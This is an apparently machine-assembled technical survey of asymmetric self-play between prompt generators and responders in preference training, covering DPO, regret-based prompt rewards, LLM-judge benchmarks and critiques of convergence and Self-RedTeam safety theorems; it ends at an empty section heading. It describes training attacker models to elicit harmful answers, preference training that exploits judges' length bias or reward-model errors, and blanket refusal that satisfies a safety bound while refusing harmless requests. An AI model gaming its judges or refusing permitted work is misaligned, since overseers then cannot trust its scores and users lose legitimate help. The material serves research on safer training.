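# Asymmetric Self-Play Between Prompt Generators and Responders in Preference Training

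## Preference training, its prompts, and games in which one player sets the task

Preference training teaches a language model which of its possible answers people prefer. A developer first trains the model to predict text, usually fine-tunes it on good example answers, and then begins preference training, using comparisons that mark one response to a prompt as better than another. A prompt is what the user types, such as a question or an instruction. The developer ordinarily chooses the training prompts beforehand and keeps them fixed during training.

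Asymmetric self-play replaces the list of prompts with another player. One policy (the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions, here a language model choosing its text) writes or rewrites the prompts, another learns to answer them, and each adapts to the other. Papers call the policy that writes prompts a creator, challenger, proposer or attacker, and the one that answers a solver or defender. *Prompt generator* and *responder* are general terms for these two roles. The idea came from work on agents in mazes and simulated robot arms, and researchers later added it to existing methods of preference training.

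### The fixed-prompt objective and the KL penalty

Most preference training aims at one target, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

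Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the responder, with trainable parameters $\theta$. The first term is the responder's average score $r(x,y)$. The second penalizes divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the responder at the start of preference training.

The score normally comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to assign scores that predict their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the first response scores two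 points higher, its chance is about 88%.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, so a responder that wanders far away ends up chasing scores that no longer mean anything. The penalty also keeps the responder from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The constant $\beta$ sets its strength, and the exact solution of the objective makes its effect visible:

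$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its score, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta=1$, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7. With $\beta=0.1$, the same advantage multiplies them by about 22,000, and the reference model has little influence. The penalty acts only on responses, so a developer who also lets the prompts change needs another way to restrain the prompt generator.

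### Direct preference optimization and preference pairs

Pursuing this objective by reinforcement learning means sampling responses, scoring them with the reward model and updating the responder, over and over. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets to the same solution with a simple classification loss. They take the formula for the best policy and solve it for the score:

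$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. Subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt and it cancels, and the Bradley–Terry rule needs nothing except that difference. Put the difference into the rule, ask for the parameters that make the observed preferences most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

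$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, both relative to the reference model. It has no separate KL term because the constraint enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The update is larger when the responder orders the pair badly, and close to zero when it already ranks $y_w$ far above $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

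DPO removes the reward model from the optimisation, but someone or something still has to pick the better response. In the original recipe, the developer samples two responses per prompt and a person chooses. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) instead sample several responses per prompt, score each with a reward model, and keep the highest-scored as preferred and the lowest-scored as rejected. Since no person is involved, this works even on prompts that a model has just written. However, an overrated response is more likely than a fairly rated one to score highest in its batch, so choosing the extremes also selects some of the reward model's mistakes.

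Offline training uses responses that people or an earlier checkpoint of the model wrote in advance, while online training samples responses from the current responder.

### Why the list of prompts matters

The objective averages only over $\mathcal{D}$, which Ye and colleagues criticize as inefficient and limited in coverage. A fixed list treats all prompts equally, although their usefulness changes as the responder improves. Under the DPO loss, for example, once the responder's implied score for the preferred answer is four points above that for the rejected one, the weight on the pair falls to about 0.02, and another pass over it wastes computation. A kind of request that is missing from the list adds no term to the average, so the responder improves on it only through what carries over from similar prompts. Learning also stops once the responder has learned all it can from the list. Both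 objections follow fairly directly from the mathematics, but only a controlled comparison can settle whether prompts written by a model fill the gaps better than a longer list of human prompts would.

Liu, Sun and Li (2024), in *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games*, describe the same situation in terms of game theory. They treat the user as player one and the language model as player two, who take turns producing text. As long as player one's behaviour is fixed, player two faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a single learner. Training becomes a game when player one also learns, because each player's best behaviour then depends on the other's.

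### Symmetric and asymmetric self-play

In self-play, chess and Go programs improve by playing against copies of themselves. Both sides have the same kind of move and the same goal. Symmetric self-play in preference training works the same way. Both players write responses to a given prompt, and a judge (any model or person that decides the outcome) prefers one of them. Ye and colleagues point to a growing family of such methods from 2023 and 2024, all of which still take their prompts from a fixed distribution, even as the responder and its opponent improve.

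In asymmetric self-play, one player sets tasks and the other does them, so the tasks change during training. The word "self" is loose because the players may be one model in two roles or two models that share no weights. Much depends on what the task-setter is rewarded for, and three reinforcement learning projects worked out different rewards before anyone tried the idea on chatbots.

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called their two players Alice and Bob, names that later work kept. Alice proposes a task by doing it in an environment, and Bob must then either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. Bob's reward is $-\gamma t_B$, where $t_B$ is the time he takes and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant, so he learns to be quick. Alice's reward is $\gamma\max(0,\,t_B-t_A)$, where $t_A$ is the time she takes,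 so she earns more when Bob is slow and she is quick. When Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the time left in the episode. In an episode of at most 30 steps, if Alice sets a 5-step task and Bob fails, she earns $(25-5)\gamma = 20\gamma$. If he fails a 12-step task, she earns only $(18-12)\gamma = 6\gamma$. Alice therefore does best by setting the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, and that task gets harder as he improves.

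The first experiment in that paper used a corridor of 25 positions, with ten runs per method. A version of Alice that moved at random helped Bob early on but later held him back, because he never saw a long journey. The version that learned started with easy tasks and built up to hard ones, and Bob's final performance matched that of an agent with a tuned exploration bonus. This is modest evidence, because the corridor is a toy environment and the test was practically the same as the self-play task, but it does show a difference between an adaptive curriculum, which follows the learner's progress, and random tasks.

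In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) took a different approach, letting the task-setter build the environment itself, such as a maze. A designer rewarded whenever the learner does badly learns to put the goal where nobody can reach it. Their method, PAIRED, therefore adds a second learner, the antagonist, and rewards the designer with the difference between the antagonist's return and that of the learner under training, the protagonist. The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both learners score zero, but a large one for a maze that only the antagonist can solve. The difference is an estimate of regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the learner actually gets. In practice, they took the antagonist's best result over several attempts minus the protagonist's average,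 which made the estimate less noisy. Protagonists trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained on random layouts or against a designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failures.

The third project, from OpenAI, went back to Alice and Bob with a simulated robot arm and a table of objects. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, had Alice move the objects for a fixed number of steps, and Bob then had to reproduce the final arrangement from the same start. Alice received 5 points if Bob failed and none if he succeeded. She got 1 more for a valid goal, meaning she had moved something and nothing had fallen off the table, and lost 3 for leaving objects outside the permitted area. The last two rewards don't depend on Bob and are there to keep Alice's goals sensible. Prompt generators for language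 models turn out to need similar terms. In a fifth of the games each player faced a past version of its opponent, for stability. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had mixed self-play with training on the real task, whereas here Bob practised only on Alice's goals and still managed many hand-designed tasks he had never seen, such as stacking blocks, in simulation.

In both Alice-and-Bob projects, Alice's own moves proved that the task was possible. A written prompt doesn't come with that proof, because a model can write a question that has no answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues work around this for arithmetic and algebra by sampling several answers to each question. They trace their method to the 2017 and 2021 papers. The prompt generator gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree with the majority, and 0 if they all agree or all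 differ. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model can be consistently wrong. In safety training, the task is an attack, meaning a prompt written to draw out a harmful answer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a single model that alternates between writing the attack and responding to it.

### Tests and judges

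Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the tests of general instruction following use a strong language model as the judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) supported this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they found that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and maths. GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten.

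The same paper documents errors by the judge. When the researchers showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, it reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded answers by rephrasing a list and inserting the copy before the original. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the padded answer in 8.7% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each did so in 91.3%.

Length is the bias that matters most for AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with its own baseline answers, and the score is the tested model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer can change that score. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The paper's correction fits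 a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how its length compares with the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero then estimates the win rate the model would have had with answers as long as the baseline's. After the correction, the same two instructions moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

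Dubois and colleagues also report that open-source models that had gone through preference training lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that training had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. The same worry applies to any method that trains against a reward model and reports its gains with a language-model judge, since the reward model and the judge may share a weakness.

Arena-Hard draws its 500 prompts from 200,000 real user queries on Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted the queries into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each query for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge, typically GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments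 per model. Among twenty leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, against 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% for MT-Bench. These figures come from the benchmark's own developers, but the MT-Bench figure is plausible for a test of 80 questions, and a small MT-Bench gain on its own is weak evidence that one training method beats another. Win rates on different tests are not comparable, because the baselines differ. A score of 60% on Arena-Hard means beating an early GPT-4 more often than not, which is a low bar by 2026.

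Safety experiments report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. *HarmBench* (2024) supplies 510 distinct harmful behaviours and counts only 58 in the older, widely used AdvBench. The judge that decides which answers are harmful is usually a model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its failures) and ran eight judges on identical outputs. The choice of judge and of the cutoff for harm changed the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two open models and two attacks, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen, but it is reason enough to distrust comparisons between attack success rates from papers that used different judges.

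A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. Safety papers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types, and a person or a model marks whether each response complies. One example is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts, such as one about killing a person, and are used to detect models that comply with everything. Each safe prompt counts for 0.4 percentage points, so a two-point difference between two models on the safe prompts is a difference of five prompts.

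## What the theory of these games promises

A prompt generator that learns needs its own reward, which determines the prompts the responder practises on. Researchers have mostly used three kinds: the negative of the responder's score, the gap between the responder's score and that of the best possible responder, and the responder's uncertainty. In the formulas below, $V(x)$ is the responder's average score on prompt $x$ over all the responses it might give.

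### Zero-sum, regret and uncertainty rewards

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the prompt generator earns

$$R_{\text{zero-sum}}(x)=-V(x).$$

*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this reward for safety training and adds a bonus for unusual prompts. Computing the reward requires only the reward model that already scores the responses. As with the mazes, though, a prompt nobody can answer earns the maximum reward.

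For regret, let $V^*(x)$ be the best possible responder's average score. Then

$$R_{\text{regret}}(x)=V^*(x)-V(x).$$

The generator gets no reward for an impossible prompt here, but $V^*$ is unknown. PAIRED, the maze method of Dennis and colleagues, replaces it with the score of a second learner, the antagonist. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) applies PAIRED to generated websites and points out that if the antagonist stops improving, the generator can no longer help the first learner improve. Ye and colleagues use no second learner. They sample several responses from the responder and subtract the worst score from the best, or the average from the best when they train online.

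Uncertainty rewards suit questions whose answers a program can check. The simplest such reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the responder's attempts that succeed. It is zero when the responder always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the responder succeeds half the time.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares several published variants. R-Zero, in which a model trains on its own questions, uses $1-2\,|p-\tfrac12|$ and subtracts a penalty for repeated questions. SPICE, which takes its questions from documents, uses a bell-shaped curve that also peaks at $p=\tfrac12$. Absolute Zero, which works on programming tasks, uses $1-p$ but gives nothing when $p=0$, so it peaks at the hardest question the responder has solved at least once. When one attempt in eight succeeds, Absolute Zero's formula gives 0.875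 and R-Zero's gives 0.25, before any penalty.

The generator aims for a success rate of one half because of how the responder learns. *WIST* (Li, Li et al., 2026), which draws its questions from web pages, samples a group of answers to each question and trains the responder on each answer's reward minus the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the update does nothing. If half are right, the differences are +0.5 and −0.5. The average squared difference is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of right answers, so the generator's reward measures how much the answers' rewards vary. When every valid question from a page has zero variance, *WIST* skips the update for that page.

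### Four prompts under each reward

Suppose a reward model scores responses from 0 to 10 and the responder has tried each of four prompts three times. It has mastered prompt A and sometimes answers B well. C is impossible, perhaps because the question has no answer. D has a good answer, but the responder has never found it. In the last column, a score of 5 or more counts as a success.

| Prompt | Sampled scores | Best possible score | Zero-sum reward | True regret | Best sample minus worst | $p(1-p)$ |
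|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mastered | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, learnable | 3, 5, 8 | 9 | −5.33 | 3.67 | 5 | 0.22 |
| C, impossible | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, never yet solved | 1, 1, 1 | 9 | −1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum reward is initially −1 for both C and D, although the responder can learn nothing from C and the most from D. Suppose the generator starts with D and the responder learns to score 9 on it. The reward for D then falls to −9 while the reward for C stays at −1, so C becomes the prompt with the highest reward. Training cannot raise the score on C, so the generator keeps writing it.

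D has a true regret of 8, B has 3.67, and A and C have zero. Training would concentrate on D until the responder's average there reached about 5.3, at which point B would be equally valuable. A prompt just beyond the responder's ability and one far beyond it both have a regret of 8, as long as the responder scores 1 and a score of 9 is possible. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* argues that a regret-maximising generator will propose easier and easier tasks until the agent begins to solve them. That follows if the best agent earns more on easier tasks, as it does when rewards shrink with the time taken, but not if a perfect answer earns the same however hard the question is.

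The practical estimate of Ye and colleagues ranks B first, at 5, and D at 0, because it relies only on evidence from the responder, which cannot solve D. In their appendix, Ye and colleagues describe low estimates for very hard prompts as an advantage, since the generator then favors prompts just beyond the responder's current ability. That is right for C, but it also leads the generator to skip D, the prompt with the most room for improvement.

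Less is lost than it seems, at least in the short run, because a preference pair from D would be two responses that both scored 1, and the responder could learn nothing from it. The estimate is in effect the score gap within the preference pair, so it measures what the responder can currently learn from its own samples. Ye and colleagues connect this gap to DPO by noting that, for a fully trained responder, it equals $\beta$ times the margin in the DPO loss. The DPO loss can therefore fall a long way on a pair with a large gap.

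D can still enter the curriculum by luck. If one in a hundred responses to D were good, the six samples per prompt that Ye and colleagues draw in offline training would include a good one about 6% of the time. When they did, the estimate would jump to 8 and D would overtake B. If the responder never produces a good answer, the estimate can change only with outside help, such as an answer from a stronger model or a person.

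The estimate also picks up noise. If all six responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will exceed the worst by about 2.5 points on average, and the prompt will look more learnable than it is.

*No Regrets* (2024) tested how much these approximations matter, using a simulated navigation task. One score was $1-p$, the agent's failure rate, which like the zero-sum reward cannot separate C from D. Training on this score matched the best method tested when only solvable levels were allowed, but performed poorly when any level was allowed, because it prioritized unsolvable ones. The paper's own method scores levels by learnability, computed from $p(1-p)$, and needs no list of solvable levels. All the methods performed similarly over the whole range of levels, but learnability did better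 on the levels that agents found hardest. The paper attributes the weak results of earlier methods to flawed approximations of regret. The experiments did not involve language models, but the logic of the four prompts is the same for navigation agents and chatbots.

### Open-ended RLHF and minimax regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model. Ye and colleagues define an "open-ended" version with two nested optimisation problems, which makes it a bilevel problem:

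$$\phi^\star\in\arg\max_{\phi}\;\mathcal{R}\big(\pi_\phi,\pi_{\text{true}};\mathcal{D},\theta^\star(\phi)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\theta^\star(\phi)\in\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

The second line is ordinary preference training, except that the prompts come from the generator $\pi_\phi$ instead of a fixed set. $\mathbb{D}$ is a divergence such as KL, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the reference model. The first line optimizes the generator, taking into account how the responder will adapt to its prompts. $\mathcal{R}$ stands for any objective that helps the responder do well on $\pi_{\text{true}}$, the prompts it will receive in use. $\mathcal{D}$ is an optional set of seed prompts.

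A developer who knew $\pi_{\text{true}}$ could train the generator to match it. Ye and colleagues assume that nobody knows it, so they borrow from rules for making decisions under ignorance. One rule spreads the training prompts evenly. Another picks the prompts with the lowest achievable score, which leads to unsolvable ones. Ye and colleagues choose minimax regret, in which the generator looks for the prompts with the largest regret and the responder tries to make that largest regret as small as possible. The appeal of this rule is its worst-case guarantee that, whatever prompts users send, the responder falls short of the best possible responder by no more than that largest regret.

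A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. A local equilibrium requires this only for small changes. Ye and colleagues remark that, under mild assumptions, the responder at a local equilibrium has the minimax-regret property.

Ye and colleagues' formula for regret has the opposite sign from the one above. It subtracts the optimal policy's reward from the responder's, so it is never positive. The generator maximises this regret and the responder minimises it. Taken literally, this means the generator would look for prompts that the responder already answers as well as possible, and the responder would learn to do as badly as it could. On the four prompts, the formula gives regrets of 0, −3.67, 0 and −8, so the maximum falls on A and C. The practical estimate has the same reversed sign, but they take its absolute value before using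 it to choose which prompts to rewrite, so the slip doesn't affect the algorithm they ran.

The paper also describes the responder's half of the regret game as equivalent to the second line of the bilevel problem. That holds only if regret includes the KL cost as well as the score, and the paper's formula includes only the score.

The equilibrium is of limited use in choosing training prompts. If a responder could learn the best answer to every prompt separately, it would end with zero regret everywhere, the generator's payoff would be zero whatever it wrote, and every choice of prompts would be equally good. The guarantee describes that end point, but doesn't show that training on high-regret prompts would reach it faster than training on a broad fixed set. The case for regret as a curriculum rests on arguments like the one about B and C, and on experiments.

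A real responder cannot learn everything, so some regret will never go away. Suppose a fifth prompt has a regret of 4 because a bigger model could answer it but this one is too small to learn how. B has a regret of 3.67, all of which the responder could remove. The generator keeps sending the fifth prompt because its regret is higher, and the responder never gets to practise on B. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this kind of stagnation in reinforcement-learning environments. It proposes a stricter objective that keeps the worst-case bound and also requires the policy to do well on the remaining levels. Its algorithm, ReMiDi, continued to learn where the ordinary regret-maximising generator had stalled.

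### The convergence theorem

Zheng and colleagues set up a zero-sum game between a responder $\pi$ and a prompt generator $\mu$:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\;J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big]$$

The diversity reward $R_{\text{div}}(x)$ is larger for prompts unlike earlier ones. The generator lowers $J$ by finding prompts that get poor responses and by finding unusual prompts. The responder can affect only the response-quality part of $J$. In each round, each player improves against the other's previous version, while a KL penalty discourages it from moving away from its own previous version.

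To measure how far a pair of policies is from a Nash equilibrium, Zheng and colleagues add up what each player could still gain by switching to its best reply:

$$\text{gap}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mu)-\min_{\mu'}J(\pi,\mu')$$

The gap is zero at an equilibrium. Their theorem bounds the gap after $T$ rounds by a constant times $T^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof uses the same exponential reweighting as the exact solution of the preference-training objective. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Over many rounds, players who update this way do nearly as well as if they had known the best fixed strategy from the start. A standard result in game theory then implies that, in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

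The theorem covers an idealised version of the algorithm. Both players begin with uniform distributions over all possible texts, whereas real training begins with a fine-tuned model. The proof also assumes that each player finds the exact optimum in every round. The KL penalties must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so longer runs take smaller steps.

The bound also applies to the averages of the policies from rounds 1 to $T$. To deploy the averaged responder, a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each prompt. Zheng and colleagues' practical algorithm returns the last version instead. The difference can matter in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where two players who keep adjusting to each other may cycle through strategies while their average strategies converge.

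The proof idealises the responder as a lookup table that handles each prompt separately and improves on every prompt by the same rule, however often the generator sends it. The responder's half of the bound would therefore also hold for a fixed distribution that gave every prompt some small probability, so the theorem offers no reason to expect adaptive prompts to beat a fixed set with full coverage. Any advantage has to come from two things the proof leaves out, limited training time and the transfer of learning from one prompt to others.

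Some signs in the paper's equations for the generator are wrong. With $V_{t-1}(x)$ for the previous responder's average score on prompt $x$, equation 3.3 amounts to

$$\mu_t=\arg\min_{\mu}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[V_{t-1}(x)-R_{\text{div}}(x)\big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{t-1})\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. Because the generator minimises this quantity, subtracting the KL term rewards big jumps away from the previous generator. The sign should be plus. With that correction, and leaving out the diversity reward, the solution is

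$$\mu_t(x)\propto\mu_{t-1}(x)\,\exp\!\big(-V_{t-1}(x)/\eta\big).$$

The paper's appendix also omits the minus sign in the exponent. On the four prompts, with equal starting probabilities and $\eta=5$, the corrected formula gives 8% to A, 16% to B and 38% each to C and D. The appendix's version gives 53% to A, the prompt the responder has already mastered. The surrounding text describes a generator that seeks low scores in small steps, so these look like slips in the write-up. The theorem still holds after the corrections, since the underlying result is standard.

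### Why the generator ends on a single prompt

Zheng and colleagues note that without a term for variety, the generator converges to a single prompt, the one with the lowest expected score. The generator minimises an average, which is lowest when all the probability is on the smallest value. If the responder had learned the best answers to all four prompts, the generator would send prompt C every time.

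As a remedy, they analyse a version of the game that subtracts $\gamma\,\mathcal{H}(\mu)$ from the objective. $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the generator, which is large when it spreads its probability over many prompts, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the term. For a given responder, the generator's best strategy becomes

$$\mu(x)\propto\exp\!\big(-V(x)/\gamma\big).$$

The fully trained responder scores 9 on A, B and D and 1 on C. With $\gamma=5$, C gets about 62% of the generator's prompts and the other three get about 13% each. With $\gamma=1$, C gets 99.9%. The entropy term therefore keeps some variety in the prompts, but the impossible one still gets the largest share. The bonus that Zheng and colleagues add to their algorithm to represent this term also has its sign reversed. It is $\gamma\log\mu_{t-1}(x)$, which is highest for the prompts that were most common in the previous round.

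The single-prompt result depends on some prompts having lower achievable scores than others, which may rarely be the case in safety training. Almost every harmful request has a safe response, even if it is just a refusal. If the judge gives top marks to a safe response on every prompt, then $V^*$ is the same everywhere, and the zero-sum reward and true regret rank prompts identically. A fully trained responder would also score the same on all prompts, so the generator would have no reason to prefer one over another. Ye and colleagues object that the game of Zheng and colleagues may produce unlearnable prompts. This objection is strongest for general instruction following, where many questions have no good answer, and much weaker for safety training. A generator can still narrow its range of prompts during safety training, since one attack that works may be enough to earn a high reward.

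### The Self-RedTeam safety theorem

In Self-RedTeam, the method of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, the prompt generator is an attacker, and the reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. A plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. According to the paper's theorem, if the attacker and responder reach a Nash equilibrium, the responder gives a safe response to every prompt.

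The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the responder gives an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the responder's score to −1, so the equilibrium score can be no higher than −1. But a responder that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The responder could then gain by switching to blanket refusal, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

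This argument assumes that the responder always gives the same response to a given prompt. Language models usually sample, so the same prompt can produce a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. Suppose a responder answers some prompt harmfully 40% of the time, scoring −1, and gives an excellent, safe answer the other 60%, scoring 1. Its average score is 0.2. If the attacker already holds the responder to an average of 0 on other prompts, it gains nothing by switching to this one, so the equilibrium remains an equilibrium. For a responder that samples, the theorem guarantees only an average score of at least 0 on every prompt.

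Blanket refusal also meets the bound. It scores 0 on every prompt, and no responder can do better against an attacker who sends only requests that deserve refusal. A responder can therefore satisfy the theorem while being safe and useless. To address this, the researchers feed the attacker harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that blanket refusal lowers the responder's reward.

The rewards they use differ from those in the theorem. The responder gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for correctly refusing or answering a prompt, and loses it otherwise. Refusing a harmless request thus earns $r_{\text{harm}}-r_{\text{refusal}}$, and a harmful answer to a prompt that the classifier considers harmless earns $-r_{\text{harm}}+r_{\text{refusal}}$. The proof needs refusals to score at least 0 and unsafe responses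 to score below 0, and both conditions hold only if $r_{\text{harm}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{refusal}}$. If the two are equal, such a harmful answer scores 0 and satisfies the bound.

Both players also earn rewards for following the required output format, and the attacker earns one for keeping the intent of the original request. One player's gain from these rewards is not the other's loss, so the full game is no longer zero-sum. Appendix B.1 of the paper treats the extra reward terms as limits on which policies the players may use, including a limit that the responder must not refuse harmless requests. According to the appendix, the theorem then applies without change. But the proof relies on comparison with a responder that refuses everything, which this limit forbids. The proof can be repaired by comparing instead with a responder that refuses harmful requests and safely answers harmless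 ones, provided the permitted policies include one. The appendix also includes the caveats that training uses finite penalties instead of strict limits, and that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

### Limited generators, imperfect judges and finite training

Both theorems let the generator choose any prompt. A real generator writes only what its training and instructions lead it to write. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a given request and earns a reward for preserving its intent. An attack that would succeed but that the attacker never writes, perhaps one in a language missing from its training data, does not train the responder. Under the limits in Appendix B.1, the guarantee covers only attackers within the permitted set. The theorem also assumes that each player can change its strategy without changing the other's. In Self-RedTeam,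 one model plays both roles, so an update that improves the attacker also changes the responder.

The safety theorem is also limited because it relies on the reward model's judgment. If the reward model rates a harmful response as safe, the responder can keep giving it at equilibrium. Ye and colleagues assume a perfect reward model that stays fixed during training. They acknowledge that their generator can move to prompts unlike those the reward model learned from, and they suggest retraining the reward model as training proceeds.

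The length of training also matters more than the tidy $T^{-1/2}$ suggests. The constant that the theorem leaves unstated depends on the number of possible texts. Written out, the bound in the proof is

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{R_{\max}\big(\sqrt{2\ln|\mathcal{X}|}+\sqrt{2\ln|\mathcal{Y}|}\big)}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Zheng and colleagues used Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For prompts and responses of 100 tokens each and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound comes to about $91/\sqrt{T}$. With such rewards, and leaving the diversity term aside, the gap can never exceed 1, so the theorem adds no information until about 8,300 rounds. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take about 830,000. In their experiments, the responder trained for 200 steps and the generator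 for 400 before the cycle repeated, and 8,300 such cycles would take about five million steps. Training may converge much faster than this bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

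## Evolving prompts against fixed prompts in general instruction following

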